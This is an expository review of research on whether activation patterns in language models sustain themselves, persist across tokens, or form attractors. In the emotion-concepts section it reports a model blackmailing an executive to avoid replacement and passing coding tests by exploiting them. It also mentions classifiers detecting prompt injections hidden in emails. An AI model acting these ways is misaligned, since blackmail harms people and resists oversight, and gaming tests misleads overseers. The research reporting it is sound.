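# Self-sustaining activation patterns in language models: do internal states spread and trap a model in a loop?

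## What would it mean for an activation pattern to sustain itself?

Language models are neural networks that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time, and they sometimes get stuck. A model may repeat a sentence until it reaches its length limit, return to the same idea for pages, or drift into the same kind of conversation again and again. A well-known example of repetition came from Google's Gemini in 2025. PC Gamer described a coding session in which the model failed to fix a bug, wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its species and all possible universes, and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) quoted Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, who called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug".

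The eighty-sixth copy of that sentence could have two different causes. A pattern of activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, may have switched on and now be keeping itself on. Or nothing inside the model may persist, and the model writes another copy because that is the most likely continuation of a page that already holds 85. Deleting the page would end the loop in the second case but might not in the first.

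Researchers lean different ways on whether internal states trap a model in a loop. *LoopGuard* (2026), a paper on stopping such loops, presents repetition as more than a surface problem of word choice, because once a model falls into repetition, the repetition can reinforce itself and become hard to escape. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, agrees that loops trap a model but locates the trap in the context, meaning the text the model has in front of it. Telling these views apart requires knowing where in a language model a pattern could persist and how it could carry over from one moment to the next.

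### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments such as "ing"; GPT-2, a small and much-studied model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, anywhere from 6 to about 100. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each token's vector separately. Write h(i, ℓ) for the vector of token i as it enters layer ℓ. In the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, slightly simplified, the layer computes

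m(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ) + Attn[h(1, ℓ), …, h(i, ℓ)]

h(i, ℓ+1) = m(i, ℓ) + MLP[m(i, ℓ)]

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers pass information to one another only through this stream.

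Attention is the one step at which tokens influence each other, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. From every vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. To update token i, it compares that token's query q with the key k(j) of each token j up to and including i, and then averages the values v(j), giving more weight to the better matches:

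output = Σ a(j) v(j) / Σ a(j), where a(j) = exp(q · k(j) / √d)

and d is the length of the key. If only two tokens are in view and their scaled matches are 2 and 0, the weights come out at 0.88 and 0.12, so the output consists mostly of the first token's value.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure picks one token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token; at temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs all the layers again. Each run is called a forward pass, and a 500-token reply takes about 500 of them.

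A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later tokens cannot change them. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with models whose tokens also attend to later ones. The program therefore computes each key and value once and stores them in the KV cache, which avoids repeating the work for old tokens each time.

In ordinary use, the cache cannot hold a mood or an obsession independently of the text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues formally that the cache carries no information beyond the residual stream and exists to save computation. The residual stream, in turn, follows from the tokens and the fixed weights. Clearing the cache and feeding the same text back in therefore reproduces every internal state, apart from rounding errors.

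There are exceptions. Some systems keep only a sliding window of recent tokens in the cache, and *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out that the retained entries may still hold information from tokens that have dropped out of the window. An experimenter can also alter the activations by hand, which leaves something in the cache that the text alone would not have produced. Experiments of this kind are needed because, as long as the text fixes the internal state, we cannot tell by watching a model loop whether the text or the state keeps the loop going. To find out, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed.

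### Three routes and no way back down

The layer equations also determine where a pattern can travel. Token i's activations at layer ℓ+1 depend only on layer ℓ at token i and earlier tokens, so influence moves up through the layers and forward through the tokens. It never moves from a later layer to an earlier one, even through the cache, because each layer reads only the cached keys and values that the same layer computed for earlier tokens.

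*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains what this means for any state that a model must keep updating. If the state after each token depends on the state before it, each new version has to sit at least one layer higher than the last, and eventually the model runs out of layers. In a 32-layer model, for example, a pattern in the output of layer 20 at token 100 can shape the output of layer 21 at token 101, which can shape layer 22 at token 102, and so on up to layer 32 at token 112. The pattern can't continue past that point because there are no higher layers.

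The pattern can still have an effect after token 112. When the model processes token 5,000, layer 21 can attend directly to token 100, provided the cache still holds that entry. The stored pattern has an effect each time the model looks it up, but it does not regenerate itself or get stronger with use.

Mozer and colleagues give an example of an error that the missing downward path can cause. A user tells a model that Fred took the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. The model recommends footwear for a river bank. When the user then asks whether Fred will find an ATM there, the model replies that this is highly likely. Earlier work on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, suggests why. The vector for "bank" mixed both meanings in the shallow layers and settled on the river meaning only in the deep layers. The shallow layers at later tokens had no access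 to that result and could fall back on the association between banks and cash machines. Newer models make this particular mistake much less often, but the architecture that allows it has not changed.

Information can get from a deep layer back to a shallow one only through the output. A pattern near the top of the stack changes which token the model picks, and that token enters at the bottom on the next pass. This channel is narrow, because a choice among 50,000 tokens conveys at most about 16 bits, whereas the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. But the model uses the channel on every pass, and the text accumulates. If a pattern makes the model write gloomy sentences, and gloomy sentences evoke the pattern, the loop can repeat until the context window is full.

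A pattern in a standard transformer can travel up through the layers, across to later tokens through the KV cache, or back into the model through the generated text. Only the last route can repeat indefinitely. Zhu and Zhu similarly note that a brief, deliberate change to the activations can have later effects through the representations it altered or the text it helped produce. Some newer designs add a direct path back. *T^2MLR* (2026), for instance, passes the output of a middle layer to an earlier layer at the next token, so the argument about running out of layers doesn't apply to such models.

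### Lasting, and keeping oneself going

Propagation means that a pattern at one layer or token affects the activations at later ones. This is a weak claim, since almost any change to a network has some effect downstream. Persistence means that a pattern stays above its usual level for a stretch of layers, tokens or conversation turns, whatever the reason.

Persistence alone is very poor evidence that an activation pattern sustains itself. Elhage and colleagues note that information a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer actively deletes it. A pattern that is strong at layer 10 and still strong at layer 30 may simply be one that no layer has removed. Persistence from token to token is also poor evidence. A model reading a long, miserable letter may well show a raised "sadness" signal at every word because it processes each word in the context of the letter so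 far.

A self-sustaining pattern must also cause its own continuation after the input that started it has gone. Neuroscientists have long used the idea in this sense. After an animal sees a cue and the cue disappears, certain neurons keep firing in a way that depends on what the cue was. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) describes this as self-sustained persistent activity. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, attribute such activity to strong positive feedback. Neural activity decays on its own, but it persists if the active cells excite one another enough to offset the decay.

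### A map with one number

The smallest system that shows the effect has a single number x and a single rule:

x → tanh(gx)

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones to between −1 and 1. The gain g sets how strongly the current value affects the next. The system starts at x = 0.1, as if some input had nudged it, and receives no further input.

With g = 0.5, the value roughly halves at each step, from 0.100 to 0.050, 0.025 and 0.012. After ten steps it is below 0.0001, so the nudge carries over to later steps but fades out.

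With g = 2, the sequence runs 0.100, 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954, 0.957. It then stays there without outside input, because tanh(2 × 0.957) is again about 0.957.

A state that the rule maps onto itself is a fixed point. With g = 2 there are three fixed points, at 0.957, −0.957 and 0. If the system is moved from 0.957 to 0.5, it climbs back through 0.762, 0.909 and 0.949. The slope of the curve near 0.957 is about 0.17, so each step shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size. At zero the slope is 2, so each step roughly doubles a small error. A system at exactly zero stays there, but after any disturbance it moves away and does not return. In general, a fixed point of a one-number map is stable when the slope there lies between −1 and 1.

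An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which the system returns after small disturbances. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) formally defines a set as an attractor if it has a surrounding neighbourhood in which every starting state leads to a path whose distance from the set shrinks to zero. The attractor's basin is the set of all starting states that end up in it. Here every positive number belongs to the basin of 0.957 and every negative number to the basin of −0.957.

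An attractor can also be a cycle. With g = −2, the value settles into alternating between 0.957 and −0.957, a cycle of length two. A cycle is a better description than a fixed value for a model that repeats a sentence, because the activations at "I" and at "disgrace" differ and the whole sequence recurs.

A system has hysteresis when its state depends on the history of its input as well as the input's present value. If we add an outside input b, the rule becomes x → tanh(2x + b). Suppose x starts at −0.957 with b at zero. As b gradually rises, x stays in the lower resting state until b passes about 0.53, when that state disappears and x jumps to the upper one. If b then returns to zero, x stays in the upper state, near 0.957, and doesn't drop to the lower one until b falls below about −0.53. So when b is zero, the system can be in either state, depending on b's earlier values.

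The same system can also imitate the rival explanation of the loop. A gain of 0.5 is too weak for any value to sustain itself, but adding a constant input of 1 changes the update to x → tanh(0.5x + 1), and the value settles at about 0.895 and stays there. This looks much like the steady 0.957 of the self-sustaining system, but when the input is removed, the value falls to 0.42, then 0.21, then 0.10. A language model that reacts afresh to repetitive text would behave like this second system, with the text as the constant input. The removal test is important because it checks for this difference by starting a pattern artificially, stopping the intervention and measuring what remains.

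### Which claims are stronger

Showing that a pattern sustains itself is a stronger finding than showing that it persists, because it identifies the cause of the persistence. Showing that it is an attractor is stronger still in one respect, because an attractor must recover from disturbance. A state can sustain itself without being an attractor. The rule x → x holds any number indefinitely, but if a disturbance changes the number, the rule holds the new one instead of returning to the old. Conversely, the zero state at g = 0.5 is an attractor, but it has no activity. Khona and Fiete exclude this case by specifying non-trivial attractors. Claiming a basin of attraction also requires trials from many starting points, some of which should end in other states.

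Hysteresis is easy to misidentify in language models because the earlier conversation stays in the context, making it part of the present input. A chatbot that answers the same question differently after a hostile conversation than after a friendly one may only be responding to different text. A convincing case would need two runs with identical text in context and different past activations.

Whether a pattern sustains itself also depends on what counts as the system. Khona and Fiete require the dynamics to be effectively autonomous, meaning that no changing outside input drives the state. If the system is the network alone, the text is an outside input that changes at every step. The requirement is easier to meet if the system also includes the text the network writes, because that text is then internal. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) analyses the whole loop,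 though it cautiously calls its measurements "attractor-like".

Much of the disagreement about loops seems to come from this choice of system. Endless repetition could be an attractor of the model and its text together even if no activation pattern sustains itself inside the model. Anyone who reports an attractor in a language model should therefore specify which system it belongs to.

### Where the analogy breaks

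The tanh map applies the same rule to one number indefinitely, whereas a transformer passes a vector through layers that each have their own weights, so no single gain g exists. A later layer can undo the amplification of earlier ones. For example, three layers with a gain of 2 would raise a value from 0.1 to 0.636, and a fourth with a gain of 0.1 would reduce it to about 0.06. Looped models are much closer to the tanh map because they send the vector through the same block of layers repeatedly. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites analyses of these models in which the vectors of most tokens end at a fixed point.

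An attractor describes where a system goes in the long run, but a forward pass also ends after a small number of layers. With a gain of 1.1, the map would eventually settle near 0.50, but starting from 0.1 it reaches only 0.27 after twelve steps, the number of layers in the smallest GPT-2. An observer who saw only those twelve values could tell that the signal was growing, but little else. Farid therefore argues that analyses across layers must replace concepts such as the attractor with versions defined over a finite number of steps.

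Generation can go on for much longer, but its state is the entire text, which grows with every token. Strictly speaking, a looping model never returns to an earlier state, since a text with 86 copies of "I am a disgrace" is a different state from one with 85. Farid therefore treats statements about loops and attractors in generation as statements about the recent tokens only. Sampling is also random when the temperature is above zero, so one unlikely token can break a loop that has lasted for hundreds. Some repetition loops may be better described as metastable, the term in dynamical systems theory for a state that holds a system for a very long time without being an attractor.

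## Do patterns spread or settle as they pass through the layers?

A small disturbance to an early layer's activations may grow as it passes through the network, changing the activations in every later layer. It may also shrink until the late layers' activations are nearly what they would have been without it, as happens near an attractor. Even a single forward pass has enough layers to measure whether the disturbance grows or shrinks.

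### One token's path through Llama

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used a method from neuroscience to study how the residual stream changes from layer to layer, treating it like brain activity changing over time. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and recorded the last token's vector before the attention step and before the MLP in each layer. This gave 64 snapshots of 4,096 numbers each for every passage.

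Each of these numbers changed gradually. Its values in consecutive snapshots had a correlation above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and the correlation rose with depth. Much of this continuity, which Fernando and Guitchounts call unexpected, follows from the architecture. Each layer only adds to the running total, so the numbers stay close to where they were when the addition is comparatively small.

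The undisturbed path shows little sign of settling. The steps between snapshots got longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model, whereas a system approaching a fixed point takes shorter and shorter steps, as in the tanh example, where the values were 0.936, 0.954 and 0.957. When the researchers compressed each vector to two numbers to draw its path, the average path curved through the early layers, then straightened and took increasingly large steps. But the vector's direction changed less and less from one snapshot to the next, so the direction may settle while the length keeps growing.

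Their evidence for an attractor comes from a more drastic test. They gave the model the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and replaced the activations at a chosen layer with points from a grid, typically ten by ten, in the plane along which the recorded vectors varied most. They then followed each displaced path over the next 12 snapshots. Paths displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the original path. Paths displaced at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those displaced at layer 31 recovered even less, though layer 31 is the last layer and leaves almost no room for recovery.

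The abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which is hard to reconcile with failure at layer 0 and recovery at layer 23. The test also used a single sentence and judged recovery in two of 4,096 dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts compare the result to a "pseudo-attractor" and suggest that such large jumps may not show how the model handles subtler changes.

### Stable regions

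A gentler test moves an activation gradually from one natural value to another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the last token's vector after the first layer, calling the two vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with the vector

A + α(B − A)

in place of A, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the output of the last layer moved. If the layers responded equally to every part of the change, the output would move steadily.

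One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the output hardly changed at first, jumped partway through and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions, which are areas where small changes to the activation barely alter the output, with sharp boundaries between them. For a pair with similar endings, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate, which they take to mean that both activations lay in the same region.

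They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. Untrained models had almost no jumps, and the jumps sharpened as training went on, so models learn these regions. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Google's Gemma did not.

A system can be insensitive to small changes without having an attractor. Rounding to the nearest whole number sends both 1.8 and 2.3 to 2, and the result changes only at the halfway points between whole numbers. But rounding is a single operation, so there are no later steps in which a disturbed value could return. A stack of layers might sort activations into classes in the same way.

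Later work gives some reason to think the layers do more than this. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) studies the same flat stretches under that name. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that plateaus become more pronounced as more layers separate the change from the measurement, which fits a correction that builds up gradually. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into a small number of recognisable parts. It combined these parts into artificial activations and found no plateaus around them. The network seems to correct changes to the activations it normally produces, but not to every similar vector.

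### What the layers correct

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the damping is selective, because a model that damped every disturbance equally would also damp useful information. Researchers commonly assume that models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the features must overlap, and each active feature produces faint false signals in others. To compute with such features, a model would need to suppress the false signals while preserving the real ones.

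At layer 2, they rotated the last token's vector towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far it had to turn before the output near the top of the model changed substantially. Some directions stood for a concept. They obtained the one for gender, for instance, by averaging the difference between activations on sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then pushed along mixtures of two such directions and fitted the curve

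(x/a)^p + (y/b)^p = 1

Here x and y are the amounts of push along the two directions when the plateau breaks, and a and b are the amounts needed to break it along each direction alone. If only the overall size of the push matters, p equals 2. If the model is especially sensitive to the two pure directions, a mixed push has to be larger to break the plateau, and p exceeds 2.

The median value of p was 2.30 for concept directions and close to 2 for random ones. Concept directions gave values above 2 in all six models. Gemma-2-9B, one of the six, had plateaus, so the Gemma exception of 2024 does not hold for the whole family. The selectivity is modest, since at a p of 2.3 an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction. The true figure may be higher, because the chosen directions probably match the model's own features imperfectly. In a toy network with known features,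 p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the researchers deliberately misaligned the directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow that plateaus could reflect broad basins of attraction, or a mechanism that returns stray activations to the surface where normal ones lie, rather than any correction of false signals.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that natural activations lie in basins, where nearby points move closer together as they pass through the layers. They drew a circle through an activation, sent every point on it through a block of layers, and recorded where the outputs bunched together and where they spread apart. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, natural activations lay in areas of bunching. A ridge where the points spread apart usually separated two natural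 activations, whereas artificial activations with matching statistics tended to share one basin. The height of the ridge alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly.

At many layers, artificial activations shrank while natural ones grew moderately. After passing through more layers, the artificial activations came to grow much as natural ones do. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers move artificial activations into more natural regions.

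Attention could cause such a recovery by fetching the missing information again from earlier tokens. To check this, Finlayson and colleagues removed the preceding text in some of their tests, except for the marker that opens a sequence. The basins remained, so in these tests at least, a token's basin does not depend on earlier text to restore it.

These basins still do not meet the earlier definition of an attractor. The circle test measures bunching relative to the surrounding area, so two nearby activations might still be drifting apart, but more slowly than activations elsewhere. It also covers only a limited block of layers, so it cannot show where the activations would end up. Artificial activations drift towards natural behaviour, which is better evidence of a pull, but this shows movement towards a broad region rather than a return to one particular state.

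The basins affect what the model writes. Adding a vector that points from English towards Chinese makes Llama 3.1 8B tend to continue English text in Chinese. On text from outside Wikipedia, the best fixed strength still left 8.2% of next tokens in a non-Chinese script. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed in the middle of the neighbouring basin, reduced this to 6.6%. In another test, the researchers pushed the activation at the first token of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused, and the activations at the following tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin too. However, those later activations may have been a response to the refusal the model had already begun writing.

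### Does attention pull tokens together?

Different tokens could also draw one another into a common state. Geshkovski and colleagues proved a theorem about this in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*. They treat each token's vector as a particle on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, because transformers rescale the vectors between steps. At every moment, token i moves along the surface towards a weighted average of all the tokens, where token j has a weight proportional to

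exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ)

The product xᵢ · xⱼ is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and β controls how much more weight attention gives to similar tokens. The LessWrong post *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* (2026) summarises the result as all the tokens eventually collapsing to a single point.

On the way there, the tokens form clusters. When β is 9, two tokens 10 degrees apart each move towards the other at a speed of about 0.08. If they are 90 degrees apart, the speed is about 0.00012, some 650 times slower. Neighbouring tokens therefore merge quickly into clusters. These clusters are metastable, meaning that they approach one another so slowly that they seem permanent.

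The theorem makes strong assumptions. Queries, keys and values must all equal the token vectors, so the learned matrices play no part. The model has no MLPs and infinitely many layers. *Part 1* reports experiments with GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT on what happens when these assumptions fail. ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly, which makes it the closest of the three to the theorem and to the tanh map. The table gives the share of token pairs with a product above 0.9, meaning the two vectors point in almost the same direction.

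| Model | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, 12 passes | about 0 | about 1 |
| ALBERT-base, more passes than in training | up to about 1 | about 1 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, 48 passes | below 0.30 | no test |
| GPT-2 small | 0.87–0.97 | no test |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01–0.16 | about 0.75 |

With random weights, ALBERT-base collapsed after about three passes. The trained version kept its tokens apart for the 12 passes it normally runs and collapsed only when the experimenters ran it for longer. The post concludes that the architecture collapses by default and that training counteracts this. Both direct comparisons support that conclusion, but two is a small sample, and tokens in trained GPT-2 small still cluster heavily.

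The mechanism in the theorem does not carry over to trained models either. In the theorem, tokens cluster because the energy, a quantity that increases as vectors align, can only rise. In every experiment with trained weights, the energy did not rise steadily.

A complete collapse would be a kind of trap, because if every token had the same vector, the model would predict the same next token at every position. But a trained ALBERT-base collapses completely only when run beyond its normal depth, and a standard transformer has no extra layers to run.

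### Attention as a memory

A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, is a memory that stores patterns as attractors. Given a damaged version of a pattern, it updates its state repeatedly until it reaches the stored original. A modern version stores vectors and compares its current state with each of them, converts the matches into weights with an exponential function, and moves to the weighted average. This update is the attention formula, with the state as the query and the stored vectors as both keys and values.

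Suppose that the network stores the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and starts at (0.55, 0.45), slightly closer to the first. Only the difference between the two numbers matters here, and each update changes it by the rule

x → tanh(βx/2)

This is the tanh map from before, with a gain of β/2. If β is 4, the difference grows from 0.1 to 0.957 and the state settles near the first pattern, at about (0.98, 0.02). If β is 1, the difference fades and the state settles at (0.5, 0.5), a blend of both memories. Whether the formula retrieves one memory or blends them all depends on how sharply it weights the matches.

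A Hopfield network applies this update to fixed memories until it settles, but a transformer layer applies it only once, and the next layer uses different matrices. The "memories" in a transformer are the other tokens in the text, and their vectors also change from layer to layer. The output doesn't have to resemble any stored key, because the values come from a separate matrix and the old state remains in the residual stream. The comparison explains how one attention step can complete a pattern, but it gives no reason to expect the whole stack of layers to settle.

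It also seems to place the source of the stable regions in the wrong part of the network. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the error correction mainly to the MLPs rather than attention, citing their own observations and those of Shinkle and Heimersheim.

### Concept attractors

According to Vasilenko's *Identity as Attractor* (2026), Chytas and Singh propose in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and Their Applications* (2025) that prompts about the same concept reach similar internal states at certain layers, whatever their wording. The proposed explanation is that the layers act as contractive maps towards an attractor for that concept. A contractive map brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating one such map leads every starting point to the same fixed point, so a model with many concepts would need different maps for different concepts.

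Vasilenko looked for the same effect in a document that defines an AI agent's identity, including its priorities, memory and style of reasoning. He ran the original, seven paraphrases and documents describing seven other agents through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and averaged each document's activations over all tokens. At layer 24, the average distance was 0.0070 among versions of the same identity and 0.0221 between those versions and the other agents' documents, where 0 means the activations point in the same direction. The separation was similar in Gemma 2 9B.

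Vasilenko calls this a geometric finding, not a dynamical one. Documents with the same meaning lie close together, but he did not show that anything pulls them there. Averages over more than a thousand tokens could be similar just because the documents discuss the same things. The distances across layers don't show a clear pull either. Among versions of the same identity, the distance rose from 0.0106 at layer 8 to 0.0121 at layer 16 and then fell. The distance to the other agents also rose and then fell.

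Two of his controls further weaken the attractor reading. Paraphrases of an ordinary financial-analyst agent also clustered, so the effect is general. And when he used only the last token's vector instead of the average, the separation disappeared, with distances of 0.234 and 0.238 at layer 8. Since the model predicts the next token from that vector, an attractor that governed the agent's behaviour should show up there. Showing a pull would require displacing an activation and watching it return, and ideally finding a point beyond which it goes to a different concept.

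### Spreading without ignition

A pattern can have wide effects without settling anywhere. According to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience, information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a "workspace" that broadcasts it to many specialised brain processes at once. It enters through "ignition", a sharp, competitive jump in activity. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the direction in activation space that, averaged over many prompts, most directly raises the model's chance of producing that word now or later.

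These directions make up a small part of the activations but have a large influence. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of the chosen item with that of another. The word-related part of a concept's representation held 6–7% of its variance, but swapping that part alone brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%. These directions also connect more broadly than others with the weights of the earlier layers that write to them and the later layers that read from them.

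This is good evidence of broadcast, but the broadcast happens within a single forward pass, without the recurrent loops that the theory describes in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues saw some competition between concepts, but they leave open whether it resembles ignition. Their results show that a small pattern can spread widely through the layers, but not that it amplifies itself.

The spread also ends in the final layers. In one test, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" ranked first across a range of layers among the concepts the researchers could read out. In the final layers, "edly" replaced it, which was the rest of the word the model was about to write.

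## Can an internal state carry over to later tokens and turns?

In the citrus test, "orange" was gone by the final layers, but the middle layers had already computed keys and values from vectors that contained it, and later tokens could attend to those keys and values. A lasting effect could come from stored entries like these or from the model recomputing the same thing from the same text. Most measurements of persistence cannot distinguish these cases.

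### How long features last

A simple way to look for a lasting state is to wait until a feature switches on and then check how strong it is some tokens later. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of each model, which gave every feature a direction in activation space. The projection of a token's vector onto that direction measures how much of the feature the vector contains. A feature's persistence at a lag of τ tokens is

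R(τ) = (average projection τ tokens after activation − overall average) / (average projection at activation − overall average)

A score of 1 means the feature is as strong τ tokens later as when it switched on, and 0 means it has returned to its usual level. If the projection averages 2 over all text, 10 when the feature is active and 4 fifty tokens later, the score at a lag of 50 is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.25.

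Luo and colleagues measured persistence at eight lags from 1 to 512 tokens, using documents from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, so each sentence made sense but the subject changed from one to the next. Any persistence due only to links between words within a sentence would appear in both kinds of text.

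The typical feature lasted much longer in natural documents than in shuffled text. Its score fell roughly as τ^−0.32 in natural documents, compared with τ^−0.87 to τ^−0.92 in shuffled text, so doubling the distance τ leaves about 80% of the score in natural documents and about 54% in shuffled text. The median score in natural documents was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, while in shuffled text it had dropped to about zero well before that.

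This is not yet evidence that the model carries the feature forward. A document about cosmology is usually still about cosmology 500 tokens later, so the later text can activate a cosmology feature again by itself. Shuffling removes the continuing subject and so most of the persistence, but that would happen whether the model carried the feature forward or computed it anew at each mention.

The shuffled text is more informative about self-sustaining patterns. When the subject changes, the model can still attend to the sentence that activated the feature, yet the typical feature fades to its usual level. A self-sustaining pattern should have persisted. The result describes the median feature in one layer of two small models, so there may be exceptions.

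Luo and colleagues also built an autoencoder with a memory. For each feature it keeps a running state h, which it updates at every token:

h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's activation at the current token, and λ sets how much of the old state to keep. The autoencoder learns a separate λ for each feature. Features with a high λ tended to follow broad subjects such as cosmology or ethnic conflict, while those with a low λ responded to specific strings, such as a JavaScript function call.

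This memory belongs to the measuring tool, not the language model. The slow features' raw activations scored 0.21 and 0.26 in the two models on a measure of how much features jump between neighbouring tokens, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 for other autoencoders. They became smooth only after the tool averaged them over time. The tool's memory is also fairly short. The slowest feature among the paper's examples has a λ of 0.918, so without new activations its state halves about every eight tokens. Such a feature can stay strong for hundreds of tokens only if it keeps activating.

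The slow features affect a model's answers. In one test, Gemma read records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these cases at the end of the suspicious passage, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance with fast features, while slow features preserved a clearer signal. Pushing Gemma's activations along the slow features' directions also changed its verdict on whether an attack had occurred. But the malicious text was still in Gemma's context, so the signal could have come from Gemma attending to that text again.

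### Emotion concepts in Claude

In people, a mood can outlast the event that caused it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something comparable in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the activations for that emotion from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

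The vectors affect the model's behaviour. In one scenario, an earlier version of the model played an AI system that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. It did so 22% of the time. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers added the "desperate" vector at 5% of the usual size of the activations.

In ordinary use, the emotion vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant at the current token. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from those a good reply would express. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those at the colon that opens the reply (0.11), but the readings at the colon predicted the reply's emotional content (correlation 0.87). The model seems to prepare a tone for its reply rather than carry over the emotion of the user's message.

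The readings also changed with events. In one coding task with an unreasonable speed requirement, the "desperate" vector grew stronger as the model's attempts failed. It dropped when the model passed the tests with a solution that exploited them, rose partway back while the model checked the solution, and dropped again at the end.

Another test shows how an earlier emotion can affect later words. A user writes that a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in the same words either way. Over the shared words, the early layers showed little difference between the two versions. The late layers kept a difference, which became large at the colon before the reply. The difference persisted over identical text, but every later token could still attend to "hard" or "good" in the context.

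The clearest evidence that the model looks emotions up came from 16 scenarios about two people in different emotional states. When the text mentioned one of them again, for instance as "her", the vector for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the other person's stayed low. This fits a model that retrieves an emotion when the text refers to the person who has it, since a mood running continuously in the background would not switch when the text moves between people.

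Sofroniew and colleagues then searched directly for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a character with a specified emotion expressed it, hid it, discussed a neutral topic, wrote a story or talked about other people. They trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the activations during the character's turns. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy was lowest for neutral topics, the case closest to a background mood.

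These results looked promising, but the classifier responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They left open the possibility that Claude has a lasting emotional state, because a classifier of this kind could miss one that the model represents in a more complicated way. The model could also hold the state implicitly in the keys and values of earlier tokens and recall it through attention.

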